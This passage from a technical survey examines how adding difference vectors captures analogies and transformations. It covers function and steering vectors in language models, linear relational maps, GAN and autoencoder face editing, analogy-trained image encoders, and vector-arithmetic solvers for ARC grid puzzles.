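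In one test, Llama-3.1-70B had to complete *salty* after a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations. The function vector for opposites raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points when it was extracted from English prompts. The vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised that of an opening bracket, by 53 points. These vectors contain the format of their examples as well as the relation, which is the same problem as with smile vectors that also make a face look more male or female.

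Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that gave similar outputs for prompts showing the same relation, even in different formats. Almost none of these heads were among those that make up the function vectors. The sum of the outputs of the heads they found, which they call a concept vector, raised the probability of *sweet* by 49, 54 and 35 points for the three formats. Concept vectors were usually weaker than function vectors when the formats matched but more consistent when they didn't.

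Researchers do not yet agree on how a model forms these vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. The average difference between outputs and inputs would be one of many such combinations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a practical test, under which a task vector has formed only if the model performs about as well with the vector inserted as it does with the examples, and better than it does with neither.

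### Theories of how training produces the addition

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind these language models, can learn to add a task vector to a query. In their model of the data, each task has a vector a, and the items in the task differ by a vector b at right angles to a. Leaving out noise and unrelated meanings, a query and its answer are

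x = 0.1a ± b and y = a ± b

with the same sign in both. The difference y − x is 0.9a for either item, so the exact condition holds by construction. The network's attention extracts a from the examples in the prompt, and the model then adds the query:

a + x = 1.1a ± b

If a and b are equally long, this has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the right answer and 0.05 with the answer that has the opposite sign.

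The new part of the proof shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution if the training data consist of questions and answers whose wording indicates the task. If the data are only lists of words and their answers, the network memorizes features of individual items and does not learn to retrieve a. The theory explains how a network can learn to use parallel differences already in its data, but not why real words should have them. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to recalling facts with single-token answers.

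In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) invented two sets of ten items each. Every ordered pair of items in a set had a relation, and both sets had the same pattern of relations. A special token, f, linked an item to its counterpart in the other set. They did not build parallel differences into the data. The network learned the relations and most of the links, and then had to find the counterpart of an item whose link it had never seen.

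A one-layer network first memorized the training facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later solved the analogies. By then, the vectors of counterparts had moved closer together, and the difference between an item's counterpart and the item pointed increasingly in the direction of the vector for f. The network was approximately computing

counterpart = item + f

The measurement used the network's output vector for the counterpart and its input vector for the item. This is the looser condition, with separate encoders for inputs and outputs, so the fit on unseen links matters most. That fit also improved, but by default the researchers withheld only 10% of the links, which is one link when each set has ten items.

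Networks with 128 or 256 dimensions were more likely to learn the analogies than those with 64 or 512, and adding layers made performance worse. The network failed when there were only 100 different relations, probably because the items' roles were too hard to tell apart.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same process in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using prompts that described two small sets of symbols. In the later layers, the hidden states of counterparts in the two sets moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. This resembles the first part of the mechanism, but it is only weak evidence that the Gemma models add a vector, because counterparts can be close without the differences between them being parallel.

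### Adding a vector or multiplying by a matrix

An affine map, Wx + b, can represent more rules than a constant vector, but fitting W normally takes a great many example pairs. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this by calculating W from the model itself. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state of *Davis* at a middle layer and o the final state from which the model predicts *trumpet*. The derivative of o with respect to s shows how each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s. It is therefore a complete matrix J obtained from a single example. They averaged over eight examples:

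W = mean of J and b = mean of (o − Js)

The predicted final state for a new subject is βWs + b, where the constant β corrects for W underestimating the size of changes.

The test covered 47 relations in GPT-J and used only facts that the model predicted correctly. A prediction counted as faithful if it led to the same first token as the model's own computation. For 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. Adding the mean of o − s to s, which is the transformation vector for this setup, and ordinary regression on eight examples both did clearly worse. The map failed for some relations that the model itself handled well, such as the one between a company and its CEO.

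The map can also be inverted. To make the model answer *guitar* instead of *trumpet*, Hernandez and colleagues added approximately W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the state of *Miles Davis*, where o′ is the final state for someone who plays the guitar. For relations where such edits succeed, the map describes something the model uses, not just a correlation.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, repeated the analysis with the word pairs from BATS. They also tried the matrix without the constant b.

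| Relations in GPT-J | Ws | βWs + b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations | 40% | 61% |

Adding a constant vector to s failed for word forms but worked well for many relations of meaning and world knowledge. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern with ordinary word vectors, where addition works best for inflections. The difference probably arises because s comes from a middle layer and o from the last, so W has to convert between the two layers' encodings as well as apply the rule. When Feucht and colleagues compared words at the same layer, addition could handle the relation between *code* and *coding*.

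Addition may do better on world knowledge because the answers repeat. Xia and Kalita counted only 13 different first tokens among the correct nationalities, compared with 47 among the plurals. Adding a constant vector that favors common nationalities will therefore often give the right answer, but no single plural is a good guess for many nouns. In Llama-7b, adding a constant predicted the colors of things correctly 45% of the time. Multiplying by the matrix alone was correct 19% of the time, and the full map, which combines the two, was correct 70% of the time.

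Scoring only the first token also makes some results look better than they are, because a stem can match the model's first token even if the matrix has not captured the ending. For nouns in *-ness*, the top prediction was only a stem in 35 of 48 cases, while for plurals it was the full correct form in all 42 cases counted.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) fit the map directly in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B about the language, tense, subjectivity or truth of thousands of sentences, then trained a linear probe on the state of the sentence alone to reproduce the model's answers. On new sentences, the F-scores for agreement with the model were about 0.9 or higher for tense and truth in both models. They were 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma for language, and 0.88 and 0.50 for subjectivity. The derivative method came close to the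 probe's scores only for truth.

The wording of the question affected Gemma more than Llama. Asking in Spanish or Italian what language a sentence was in lowered Gemma's scores by 12.5 points on average compared with asking in English or Chinese. Llama's score dropped only for Italian, by 6.7 points.

These probes choose among two to 20 answers, so they are closer to classifiers than to maps that produce a new item. A high score on them, as on any probe, does not mean that a transformation vector would work. Valer and colleagues also note that a relation can look linear because the model gives almost the same answer every time, as Gemma did for subjectivity.

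*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) sets a harder task. Its affine probes predict the output vector of the answer's first token, and the search covers the model's whole vocabulary. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts a right answer as 1 if it ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. On subjects held out from training, the mean ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. So an affine map can recover many facts about new subjects, but it needs far more data than subtracting one vector from another.

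### Steering vectors as a test of transfer

Adding a steering vector to new prompts tests whether an averaged difference transfers to them. The test is lenient because the vector only has to raise the probability of the desired answer relative to the alternative.

Steering vectors still vary widely in how well they work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested them in Llama-2-7b-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. The share of samples that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset, and 50% is no better than chance.

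The success rate depended less on the type of prompt than on the behavior. Vectors computed from the same samples with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 but worked about equally well on average. Quite different directions can therefore influence the same behavior, so a vector's success doesn't show that it is the model's only representation of that behavior.

In the datasets where steering worked best, the differences pointed in similar directions, and the states with and without the behavior formed separate groups along the steering vector. Where the groups overlapped, adding the vector had much less consistent effects.

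The number of examples needed also depends on how closely the differences agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) drew samples of increasing size from each of 36 datasets and compared the resulting vectors with one based on 500 examples. On datasets that were easy to steer, the vectors approached their final direction with fewer examples.

A vector can still be unreliable even when adding more examples no longer changes it. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different samples of the same dataset had cosine similarities above 0.99, even though many of the datasets were hard to steer. Averaging removes variation from the estimated vector, but new prompts still vary, so only tests on individual prompts can show how often the vector will fail.

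## Images: editing attributes and training an encoder for analogies

Image networks have no co-occurrence counts to make the differences between their vectors parallel, so the arithmetic works only if the vectors happen to suit it or someone trains them for it. In 2015, Radford and colleagues relied on the vectors happening to suit it. Reed and colleagues trained theirs for it.

### The face arithmetic of 2015

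Radford and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on about 350,000 faces cropped from photos on the web. A GAN has two networks that compete during training. The generator turns random vectors into pictures, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photos.

A GAN has no encoder, so they couldn't compute the vector of a given photo. Instead, they took faces that the generator had drawn and used the random vectors behind them. They averaged the vectors of three smiling women, three women with neutral expressions and three neutral men, and computed

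smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

The generator drew a smiling man from the computed vector. Adding a little random noise to that vector produced eight more faces. The same arithmetic on pixels produced a noisy overlay of misaligned faces.

The results were unstable with only one face per concept. One likely reason is that a vector computed from single random draws tends to be too long. Another is that the smiling woman and the neutral woman are different people, so the difference between their vectors also includes changes in hair, pose and lighting. Averaging three faces reduces these accidental differences, but it also makes the query an average of three men, so the experiment can't show whether the arithmetic keeps a particular man recognizable.

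Radford and colleagues offered only pictures as evidence. They gave no success rate and did not test whether a vector for something else would have worked as well. Their second demonstration is somewhat stronger because the vector had to work on faces that were not used to compute it. They computed a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, then added it in small steps to random faces, which made the heads turn. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile arithmetic with a later generator, PgGAN, and again judged the results by eye.

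### Attribute vectors in autoencoders and later generators

Editing a real photo requires an encoder. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) trains one by combining a variational autoencoder with a GAN. The autoencoder's decoder is also the GAN's generator, and training compares the discriminator's internal features for the original and the reconstruction instead of their pixels.

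They trained this network on the 202,599 photos in CelebA without using the labels, then computed a difference of means for each of the 40 labeled attributes. Adding the vector for bangs gave people bangs that matched their own hair in color and texture, so the decoder fitted the change to the face. The attributes for being male and having a mustache were entangled, which balanced samples can reduce. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) computed its eyeglasses vector from far fewer photos, 1,000 with eyeglasses and 1,000 without. With its smile vector, larger steps made the smile more obvious.

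White evaluated such vectors by using them as classifiers. A photo counts as smiling if the dot product of its vector with the smile vector is high enough. Average accuracy over all 40 attributes was 86% with an autoencoder and 84% with a GAN that had an encoder. But these averages include rare attributes such as baldness, for which a classifier can score well by almost always answering no. For smiling, where a constant answer would be right 52% of the time, the accuracies were 87% and 68%. As with any probe, even a high score shows only that the vector detects smiles, not that adding it produces them.

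Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, scored generated faces for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors from which the faces were generated. To edit a face with the vector z, they moved it to z + αn, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The edit still adds a fixed direction, but that direction comes from the classifier instead of from subtracting two means.

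The classifiers were over 95% accurate on faces with clear-cut attributes. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. Small moves across the boundary worked well, but large ones produced a different person. Shen and colleagues calculated that almost all random vectors with 512 entries lie within 5 units of any such boundary. A longer move therefore leads to vectors that the generator would almost never have received in training.

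They also separated entangled attributes without rebalancing the data. If n₁ is the direction for age and n₂ the one for eyeglasses, the corrected direction for age is

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

With n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ = (0, 1), this gives (0.8, 0), and moving in that direction doesn't change the eyeglasses score. The correction needs no photos of rare combinations, but it depends on how well the second classifier's direction represents its attribute. Editing a real photo first requires finding a vector from which the generator can reproduce it, either by a search or with an additional encoder.

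Image-editing systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly take their instructions in words. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) compares systems such as FlowEdit, IC-Edit, OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 on tasks that include changing the viewpoint, the number of objects and their size. Of these four, the Qwen model scored highest on all eight types of complex and spatial edits, and its lowest score was for changes of size. Many current editors, including those in *DecFlowEdit* (2026) and *DiTailed* (2026), use flow matching. A flow-matching model typically turns noise into a picture over a series of steps, computing each change from the instruction and the current picture, so it has no fixed vector for "add a smile". The user also doesn't need to supply an example pair, which is convenient unless the change is easier to show than to describe.

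### A loss that rewards correct analogies

Reed and colleagues did not wait for suitable differences to appear. They trained the encoder f and the decoder g together to minimize

L_add = Σ ‖d − g(f(c) + f(b) − f(a))‖²

where the sum runs over the training analogies and d is the correct answer picture. This loss only compares pictures, so a decoder could achieve a low value by correcting vectors that are in the wrong place. They therefore added a second term with a weight of 0.01:

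R = Σ ‖f(d) − f(c) − T‖²

Here T is the step added to the query, which for L_add is f(b) − f(a). The term R penalizes departures from a parallelogram in the latent space. It matters when one applies a rule several times without decoding and re-encoding after each step.

Repeated addition has a problem with rotation. After k steps, the vector is

f(c) + k(f(b) − f(a))

and these points lie on a straight line, while the views of a turning object form a closed loop. The line never comes back to f(c) unless the difference is zero, for the same reason that no cyclic rule has a constant vector. Suppose that an encoder places four views of an object, a quarter turn apart, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first turn gives the difference (−1, 1). Adding it four times to (1, 0) leads to (0, 1), (−1, 2), (−2, 3) and (−3, 4), although the fourth turn should have restored (1, 0). A decoder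 could in principle draw the same picture at regular intervals along the line, but Reed and colleagues expected this to make training much harder.

### Two steps that depend on the query

Their alternatives compute the added step from both the transformation vector v = f(b) − f(a) and the query. In the first, L_mul, entry l of the step is

Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼₗ vᵢ f(c)ⱼ

where W is a three-dimensional table of learned weights. For one fixed example pair, this amounts to multiplying the query's vector by a matrix, and a matrix can describe a rotation. In the quarter-turn example, the right step at a point (x, y) is (−x − y, x − y). It takes (1, 0) through the other three views and back to the start. With 512 entries per vector, W would contain about 134 million weights, so Reed and colleagues built it from three smaller tables.

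The second alternative, L_deep, replaces the product by a small network h with several layers:

d = g(f(c) + h(v, f(c)))

The experiment comparing the three versions used 48 × 48 pixel images of colored shapes. The images varied across four shapes, eight colors, four sizes, five positions in each direction and 24 angles. Each version trained for 200,000 steps on 25 analogies at a time. The test measured the squared pixel error after each version applied a rule up to four times.

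| Rule and number of steps | Addition (L_add) | Product (L_mul) | Small network (L_deep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 1 | 8.39 | 8.04 | 1.98 |
| Rotation, 4 | 21.5 | 14.2 | 2.87 |
| Scaling, 1 | 5.57 | 4.36 | 3.97 |
| Scaling, 4 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 11.9 |
| Translation, 1 | 5.44 | 4.24 | 3.84 |
| Translation, 4 | 7.45 | 6.90 | 4.61 |

For one rotation step, the error of plain addition is about four times that of the small network, and after four steps it is more than seven times as large. For translation, which does not return to its start, the gap is small, with errors of 5.44 and 3.84 for one step. We would expect this pattern if the constant step limits addition. All three models did badly on the fourth scaling step, probably because the shapes came in only four sizes. Reed and colleagues did not report the error for returning the query unchanged, so the differences between the models are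 easier to interpret than the errors.

The product did hardly better than addition on a single rotation step. Reed and colleagues suspected that such models are hard to train, but the formula itself is also limited. In 24 examples of the same 15-degree turn, one from each starting angle of the same shape, each difference begins where the previous one ends, so the differences add up to zero. The product is linear in the difference, so the 24 steps it computes for any one query must also add up to zero. But the steps should be identical, because all the examples show the same turn, and identical steps can only add up to zero if each of them is zero. This argument doesn't apply to the small network, because it is not linear in the difference.

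### Sprites and cars

The second dataset came from an open-source video game project. It contained 672 characters, drawn at 60 × 60 pixels and shown from four viewpoints as they walk, slash, thrust, shoot and cast spells. A model received images of one character in two poses and had to apply the same change to a new character. Reed and colleagues trained on 500 characters and tested on 100 others.

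Here they compared addition with a method that needs no subtraction. They divided each vector into one part for identity and one for pose, and trained the network to draw a picture from the identity part of one image and the pose part of another. This method transfers a pose by combining the query's identity part with the example output's pose part. In a third version, they trained the network to predict labels for the character's attributes, such as hair, armor and weapon, from the identity part.

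| Method | Spellcast | Shoot | Average of five animations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 41.0 | 77.6 | 56.0 |
| Separate identity and pose | 40.8 | 79.8 | 56.5 |
| Separate, with attribute labels | 13.3 | 40.8 | 23.0 |

On this task, addition and copying were equally good, while the labels describing the characters' appearance reduced the error by more than half. Reed and colleagues suggest that details such as the color of an arm cover so few pixels that they barely affect the picture loss, but they give a classifier a strong signal.

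Copying can only reproduce a pose that the example shows, while a transformation can be applied repeatedly to continue a movement. Reed and colleagues combined the two ideas, using the small network to advance the pose part and keeping the identity part unchanged. They showed pictures of the resulting model extending walking, thrusting and turning sequences over several frames.

The car images were rendered from 199 3D models at 24 angles. Turning a car is harder than turning a flat shape because hidden parts come into view. The network had to learn from 100 cars how unfamiliar ones look from other sides. Its repeated turns, forward and backward, look plausible, but no pixel error is reported for them. The only reported numbers measure how well the vector's identity and pose parts were separated, by testing what each part can distinguish (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The identity part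 contained no usable information about pose (50.1), but the pose part still distinguished one car from another fairly well (85.2), so copying it could also transfer some of the example car's appearance.

### Arithmetic on photographs

Drawings and renderings differ in a few controlled ways, unlike photographs. In *VASR*, Bitton, Yosef and colleagues (2022) tested the arithmetic on photos of whole scenes, using encoders trained for other purposes. One problem pairs a photo of a man swinging on a rope with a photo of a monkey swinging, then gives a photo of a man shivering. The answer is a photo of a monkey shivering.

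Bitton and colleagues built the analogies from a collection of 125,000 photos with labels for what happens in each, who does it and with what. A program looked for two photos whose labels differed in one respect, such as man and monkey, then for a second pair with the same difference, and produced over 500,000 analogies. Five people solved each analogy in a sample, and the researchers kept the 3,820 on which at least three chose the same answer. In the test portion of the sample, the majority chose the program's answer 79% of the time.

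Each problem has four options. In the easy version, the three wrong options are random photos. In the difficult version, some wrong options resemble the query but lack the change (a shivering man), and others show the change in the wrong scene (a monkey doing something else). The arithmetic method picks the option with the highest cosine similarity to c + b − a. ViT and Swin are two of the four encoders tested, and rows without a named encoder use ViT.

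| Method | Random wrong options | Difficult wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to c + b − a, ViT | 86% | 50.3% |
| Nearest to c + b − a, Swin | 86% | 52.9% |
| Nearest to the example output, b | 84.4% | 45.8% |
| Nearest to the query, c | 77.6% | 24.7% |
| Classifier trained on c + b − a | 83.7% | 47.4% |
| Classifier trained on a, b and c separately | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| People | | 90% |

The 86% in the easy version is almost no evidence that the transformation vector helps, since choosing the photo most like the example output does nearly as well. In the difficult version, the arithmetic beats the query-only baseline, which is at chance, by 25 points, but most of this gain comes from the example output's term in the sum, b. Searching from b alone, which amounts to looking for any photo with a monkey in it, already gets 45.8%, and the full arithmetic with the same encoder adds only 4.5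 points. When the example output resembles the answer, a search from b alone is needed as a baseline in addition to the query-only one.

With eight options instead of four, accuracy on the difficult version fell to between 27% and 31%, where chance is 12.5%. The classifiers were trained on about 150,000 automatically generated analogies. The one that received the three vectors separately scored 7.5 points higher than the one that received only their sum, so the sum discards information useful for finding the answer. The better classifier scored only 2 points higher than the best untrained arithmetic.

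*A Unified View of Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (2024) objects that when each photo is encoded separately, the photos are compared only at the end, when details relevant to the relation may be lost. Its networks instead received all the photos of a problem in a single image. Several did no better than chance, while the others typically scored above 50%, so encoding the photos separately can't be the only difficulty.

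A newer test compares images with words directly. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) took the word analogies published by Mikolov's group and collected five to ten photos for each word. They excluded plurals, participles and adverbs because words such as *car* and *cars* would have mostly the same pictures, which left 15,455 analogies over 746 concepts. They averaged over each concept's photos to get its image vector, then ranked all the concepts by closeness to the vector computed for each analogy.

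Every text encoder placed the right answer in the top ten more than 75% of the time, and every image encoder less than 45% of the time. The image encoders' average rank for the right answer was above 100, compared with 373.5 for random ranking. Random ranking is a weak baseline, so part of the image encoders' success may again come from concepts that look alike. Larger image encoders did slightly better.

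Gideoni and colleagues attribute the gap to what photos can show. Pictures of Paris and France need not differ in the way that pictures of London and the United Kingdom do, even though the words do. CLIP, which trains image and text encoders together, had the best image encoders but the worst text encoders. This fits the explanation, because joint training makes each encoder's representations more like the other's. The test therefore partly measures how well photos can stand in for words, so the low scores don't rule out good arithmetic for visual changes such as color or pose.

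### What the training buys and what it costs

Training for analogies produces an encoder whose differences are useful for the chosen rules, and a decoder that can draw an answer without a list of candidates. It also lets the step depend on the query, which made rotation possible. It doesn't guarantee that a model can apply a new kind of rule. Reed and colleagues tested the shape models on the same three kinds of rules used in training, so only the combination of pictures was new.

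Training an encoder this way requires a correct answer picture for every analogy, and someone has to know which pairs show the same change. This is easy when a program draws the pictures. The 100 training cars, seen from 24 angles, give 2,400 images and 2,400 example pairs for a turn of 15 degrees. Any two different pairs make an analogy, so there are about 5.8 million analogies, counting both orders. It is much harder with photographs, as the effort behind VASR shows, because two photos rarely differ in only one way.

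Reed and colleagues noted that their sprite model needed hundreds of examples of each animation, which defeats the purpose if an artist has to draw them first. So they tested how well it worked with only a few examples of a new animation, spellcasting.

| Method | Error with 6 examples | Error with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42.8 | 41.0 |
| Separate identity and pose | 19.3 | 16.3 |
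| Separate, with attribute labels | 15.0 | 10.4 |

Extra examples hardly improved vector addition. The methods with separate parts did much better, although they had the advantage of averaging a character's identity over several views. If labels for the underlying attributes are available, they may help more than additional analogies would.

An option that takes less compute is to leave the encoder as it is and train only the part that applies the change. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, average the differences from a few example pairs in an existing image encoder, then train a generator to produce the answer from that average and the query. This resembles L_deep, with a much larger network in place of h. It still requires analogies to train on, and it only makes sense if the encoder's differences already contain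 the rule. When software can apply the rule, one can check this before training. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test that adds a red patch to chest X-rays, encodes both versions of each, and measures how closely the differences agree in direction.

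## Grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of colored-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. It tests how well a system can learn a new rule from very few examples. Each puzzle, called a task, shows a few example pairs of input and output grids that follow the same hidden rule, such as "fill the cells below each colored cell with its color". The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) reports that the training tasks have 3.3 example pairs on average and usually one input grid to solve.

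Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells and use up to ten colors. An answer counts only if its size and every cell are right, although solvers usually get two attempts. Solvers have no list of candidates to search, and a 10 × 10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible colorings, so a system based on vector arithmetic needs a decoder. Many of the rules are conditional or map different inputs to the same output, and no encoder can give such rules a constant transformation vector.

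The original set, ARC-1, has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. Its harder successor, ARC-2, has 1,000 for training and 120 for evaluation. Both also have private tasks for competitions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on an annual ARC competition, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-1 tasks, and at least two testers without special training solved each ARC-2 task.

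AI systems have nearly caught up with humans. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best competition score of 91.25% on the private ARC-2 tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The newest version, ARC-3, puts the solver in an interactive environment instead of showing example pairs, so there are no pairs from which to compute a transformation vector. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

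Systems that use transformation vectors score far lower. Researchers have tried three designs, which differ in how much of the system they train for vector arithmetic.

### An autoencoder that was not trained on analogies

Thoms and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder only to rebuild grids. They took about 1,950 grids from 300 of the ARC-1 training tasks and added recolored, rotated and mirrored copies to reach about 40,000. The network needs inputs of equal size, so they enlarged each grid as far as it would fit into 30 × 30 cells and filled the rest with black. The encoder reduced each grid to 128 numbers. To solve a task, they averaged the differences between the encoded outputs and inputs of its example pairs, added the result to the query's vector, decoded the sum and shrank the decoded grid to the size of the correct answer.

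The last step uses information that a solver isn't supposed to have. It also removes noise, since shrinking merges many decoded cells into one. With this help and three attempts per task, the system solved 8 of the 400 evaluation tasks (2%). The attempts differed only in the encoder's random draws. The best hand-written program of the time solved 21%.

The system also solved 14 of the 160 tasks (8.8%) in ConceptARC, a set arranged by 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each task has three test grids. The averaged vector was right on 53% of the counting grids but on no more than 10% of the grids for any other concept, and counting accounts for about half of its correct answers. This may be partly because the system is given the answer's size. If the answer is a strip with one cell for each object, its size reveals the count.

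One of the solved tasks is to fill the cells below each colored cell in a 3 × 3 grid. This rule leaves an already filled grid unchanged, so no constant vector can represent it exactly. The success shows that a decoder, helped here by the shrinking step, can make up for an inexact vector on small, simple grids.

Thoms and colleagues also measured the share of correct cells. They compared the average difference with the difference from the example whose input was closest to the query. The table shows the results for the evaluation tasks.

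| Cells counted | Average vector | Nearest example's vector |
|---|---|---|
| All cells, 30 × 30 grid | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| All cells, correct size | 60.5% | 58.7% |
| Without black cells, 30 × 30 grid | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| Without black cells, correct size | 33.3% | 32.8% |

Black is the usual background color, and the padding adds more of it, so the scores in the first two rows mostly reflect correctly predicted background. Even 60.5% is less impressive given Haim and McNamee's finding that, on 120 of the same evaluation tasks, returning the query unchanged gets 54.5% of the cells right without any knowledge of the correct size.

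The two ways of choosing the vector hardly differed in performance. Each solved eight evaluation tasks, though not exactly the same eight, and the average vector solved more ConceptARC tasks. In one simple puzzle about aligning shapes, the nearest example's vector came closer to the answer. In a harder puzzle, the average vector gave a prediction close to the query. Thoms and colleagues suspect that the examples' vectors pointed in opposite directions and canceled out.

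In a regression predicting cell accuracy, the strongest predictor was the similarity between a task's example inputs and outputs (a standardized coefficient of 0.68), followed by how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the task's grids (0.48). Thoms and colleagues interpret high similarity as a sign of a simple rule. But copying the query grid also scores well on these tasks, so the correlation does not show that the transformation vector helped.

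The second predictor suggests that encoding was a bottleneck. The autoencoder rebuilt large areas of one color well but often lost narrow lines, and no vector can restore what the encoder has discarded. The number of example pairs made no difference (−0.002), although more pairs should have helped if noise in the estimated vector had been the main problem.

### Training through the averaged difference

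*On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space* (Dats, 2026) trains the encoder and decoder to work with this arithmetic. The encoder processes each grid separately. A step with no trainable parameters then subtracts each example's encoded input from its encoded output, averages the differences (the least-squares estimate of a shared vector), and adds the average to the encoded query. The decoder produces the output grid from the result. It never receives the example pairs, so it gets information about their rule only through the averaged difference.

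Training minimizes only the errors in the decoded grid. This loss resembles the additive loss of Reed and colleagues, but it uses several example pairs and omits their term that penalizes departures from a parallelogram. Since the error depends on the averaged difference, training adjusts the encoder to make that difference more useful for predicting the correct grid.

The comparison system was a transformer that reads all the grids together and relates them through attention. Its computation grows with the square of the number of examples, whereas computation grows linearly when each grid is encoded separately. Dats trained every system from scratch on RE-ARC, a program that generates additional example pairs for ARC's training tasks, and tested them on 400 ARC tasks.

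| System | Relative compute | Solved | Solved after test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention baseline | about 4 | 3% | 19% |
| Averaged difference | 1 | 6% | 26% |
| Averaged difference, larger network | about 4 | 8% | 33% |

Test-time training temporarily updates a network's weights for the task at hand. On ARC, one can treat each example input in turn as the query and train the network to produce its known output. After the network has answered the real query, one restores the original weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that the method raised accuracy on ARC up to sixfold. A language model with 8 billion parameters reached 53.0% on the public validation tasks.

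The averaged difference solved about 24 tasks, and attention solved about 12. After test-time training, the gap widened to about 28 tasks. The larger network, which used about as much compute as the baseline, increased the lead in both cases. Most of the tasks it could solve still required changing the weights as well as using the vector.

In an ablation, Dats built up the system one component at a time. A version with a separate difference for each position in the grid solved 3% of the tasks, or 15.5% after test-time training. Using one difference for the whole grid raised these scores to 5% and 24.5%, and also encoding each cell's row and column raised them to 6% and 26%. Switching to a single difference plausibly helped so much because a difference tied to a position transfers only if the query has its objects in the same places as the examples.

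The differences within a task also became nearly parallel. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.92, an angle of 23 degrees, compared with 0.01 between tasks. Dats stresses that these clusters formed without task labels, but the training grouped the pairs by task and averaged the differences within each group, so some agreement was to be expected. Despite this high similarity, only 6% of tasks were solved, so nearly parallel differences are far from sufficient for exact answers.

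### Differences in frozen image encoders

Haim and McNamee used DINOv3 and MAE, two networks trained on unlabeled images, as their encoders, and kept the weights fixed rather than training them on grids. They drew each grid as a picture and took the network's 1,024-entry summary vector at one of its 24 layers. They then computed differences between these vectors.

To check whether the pictures alone could explain the results, the researchers repeated the tests with DINOv3's architecture using random weights, with only its first layer using random weights, and with each picture's pixels projected at random onto 1,024 numbers.

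The first test was whether a single difference is enough to identify its task. ARC-GEN generated 500 pairs for each of 794 tasks. Haim and McNamee assigned each of the 397,000 differences to the task whose average difference was closest, leaving that pair out of its task's average. The assignments were correct 87.2% of the time with DINOv3 and 86.9% with MAE, compared with 0.13% by chance.

Many tasks use characteristic colors, so an encoder could identify them from their colors. To rule this out, Haim and McNamee recolored every pair independently, and the trained encoders still identified 75.5% to 77.5% of the tasks. Accuracy was about 84% when they rotated or reflected the tested pair so that its orientation never matched that of the reference pairs.

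In the second test, they averaged the differences from a task's example pairs, added this average to the query and searched for the nearest output in the dataset. The table shows the results of the first test and how much adding the average improved on searching from the query alone.

| Measure | Trained encoders | Untrained networks | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks identified from one pair | 86.9–87.2% | 29.4–38.3% | 43.9% |
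| Retrieval gain on ARC-1, in points | 30.5–31.3 | 15.7–16.2 | 3.9 |
| Retrieval gain on ARC-2, in points | 14.4–16.8 | 8.3–8.4 | 3.1 |
| Retrieval gain on ARC-GEN, in points | 17.4–21.5 | 7.6–8.1 | 4.4 |

On ARC-1, the trained encoders found the right output among 1,782 candidates 30.5% to 32.0% of the time from the query alone, and 61% to 63% of the time with the transformation vector added. The gain of about 31 points is good evidence that the vector helped, but the trained encoders also had more room to improve than pixels, which scored 48.1% from the query alone. After the addition, the trained encoders led pixels by roughly 10 points. In the much larger ARC-GEN test, with 368,442 candidates, pixels did about as well as the trained encoders after the addition.

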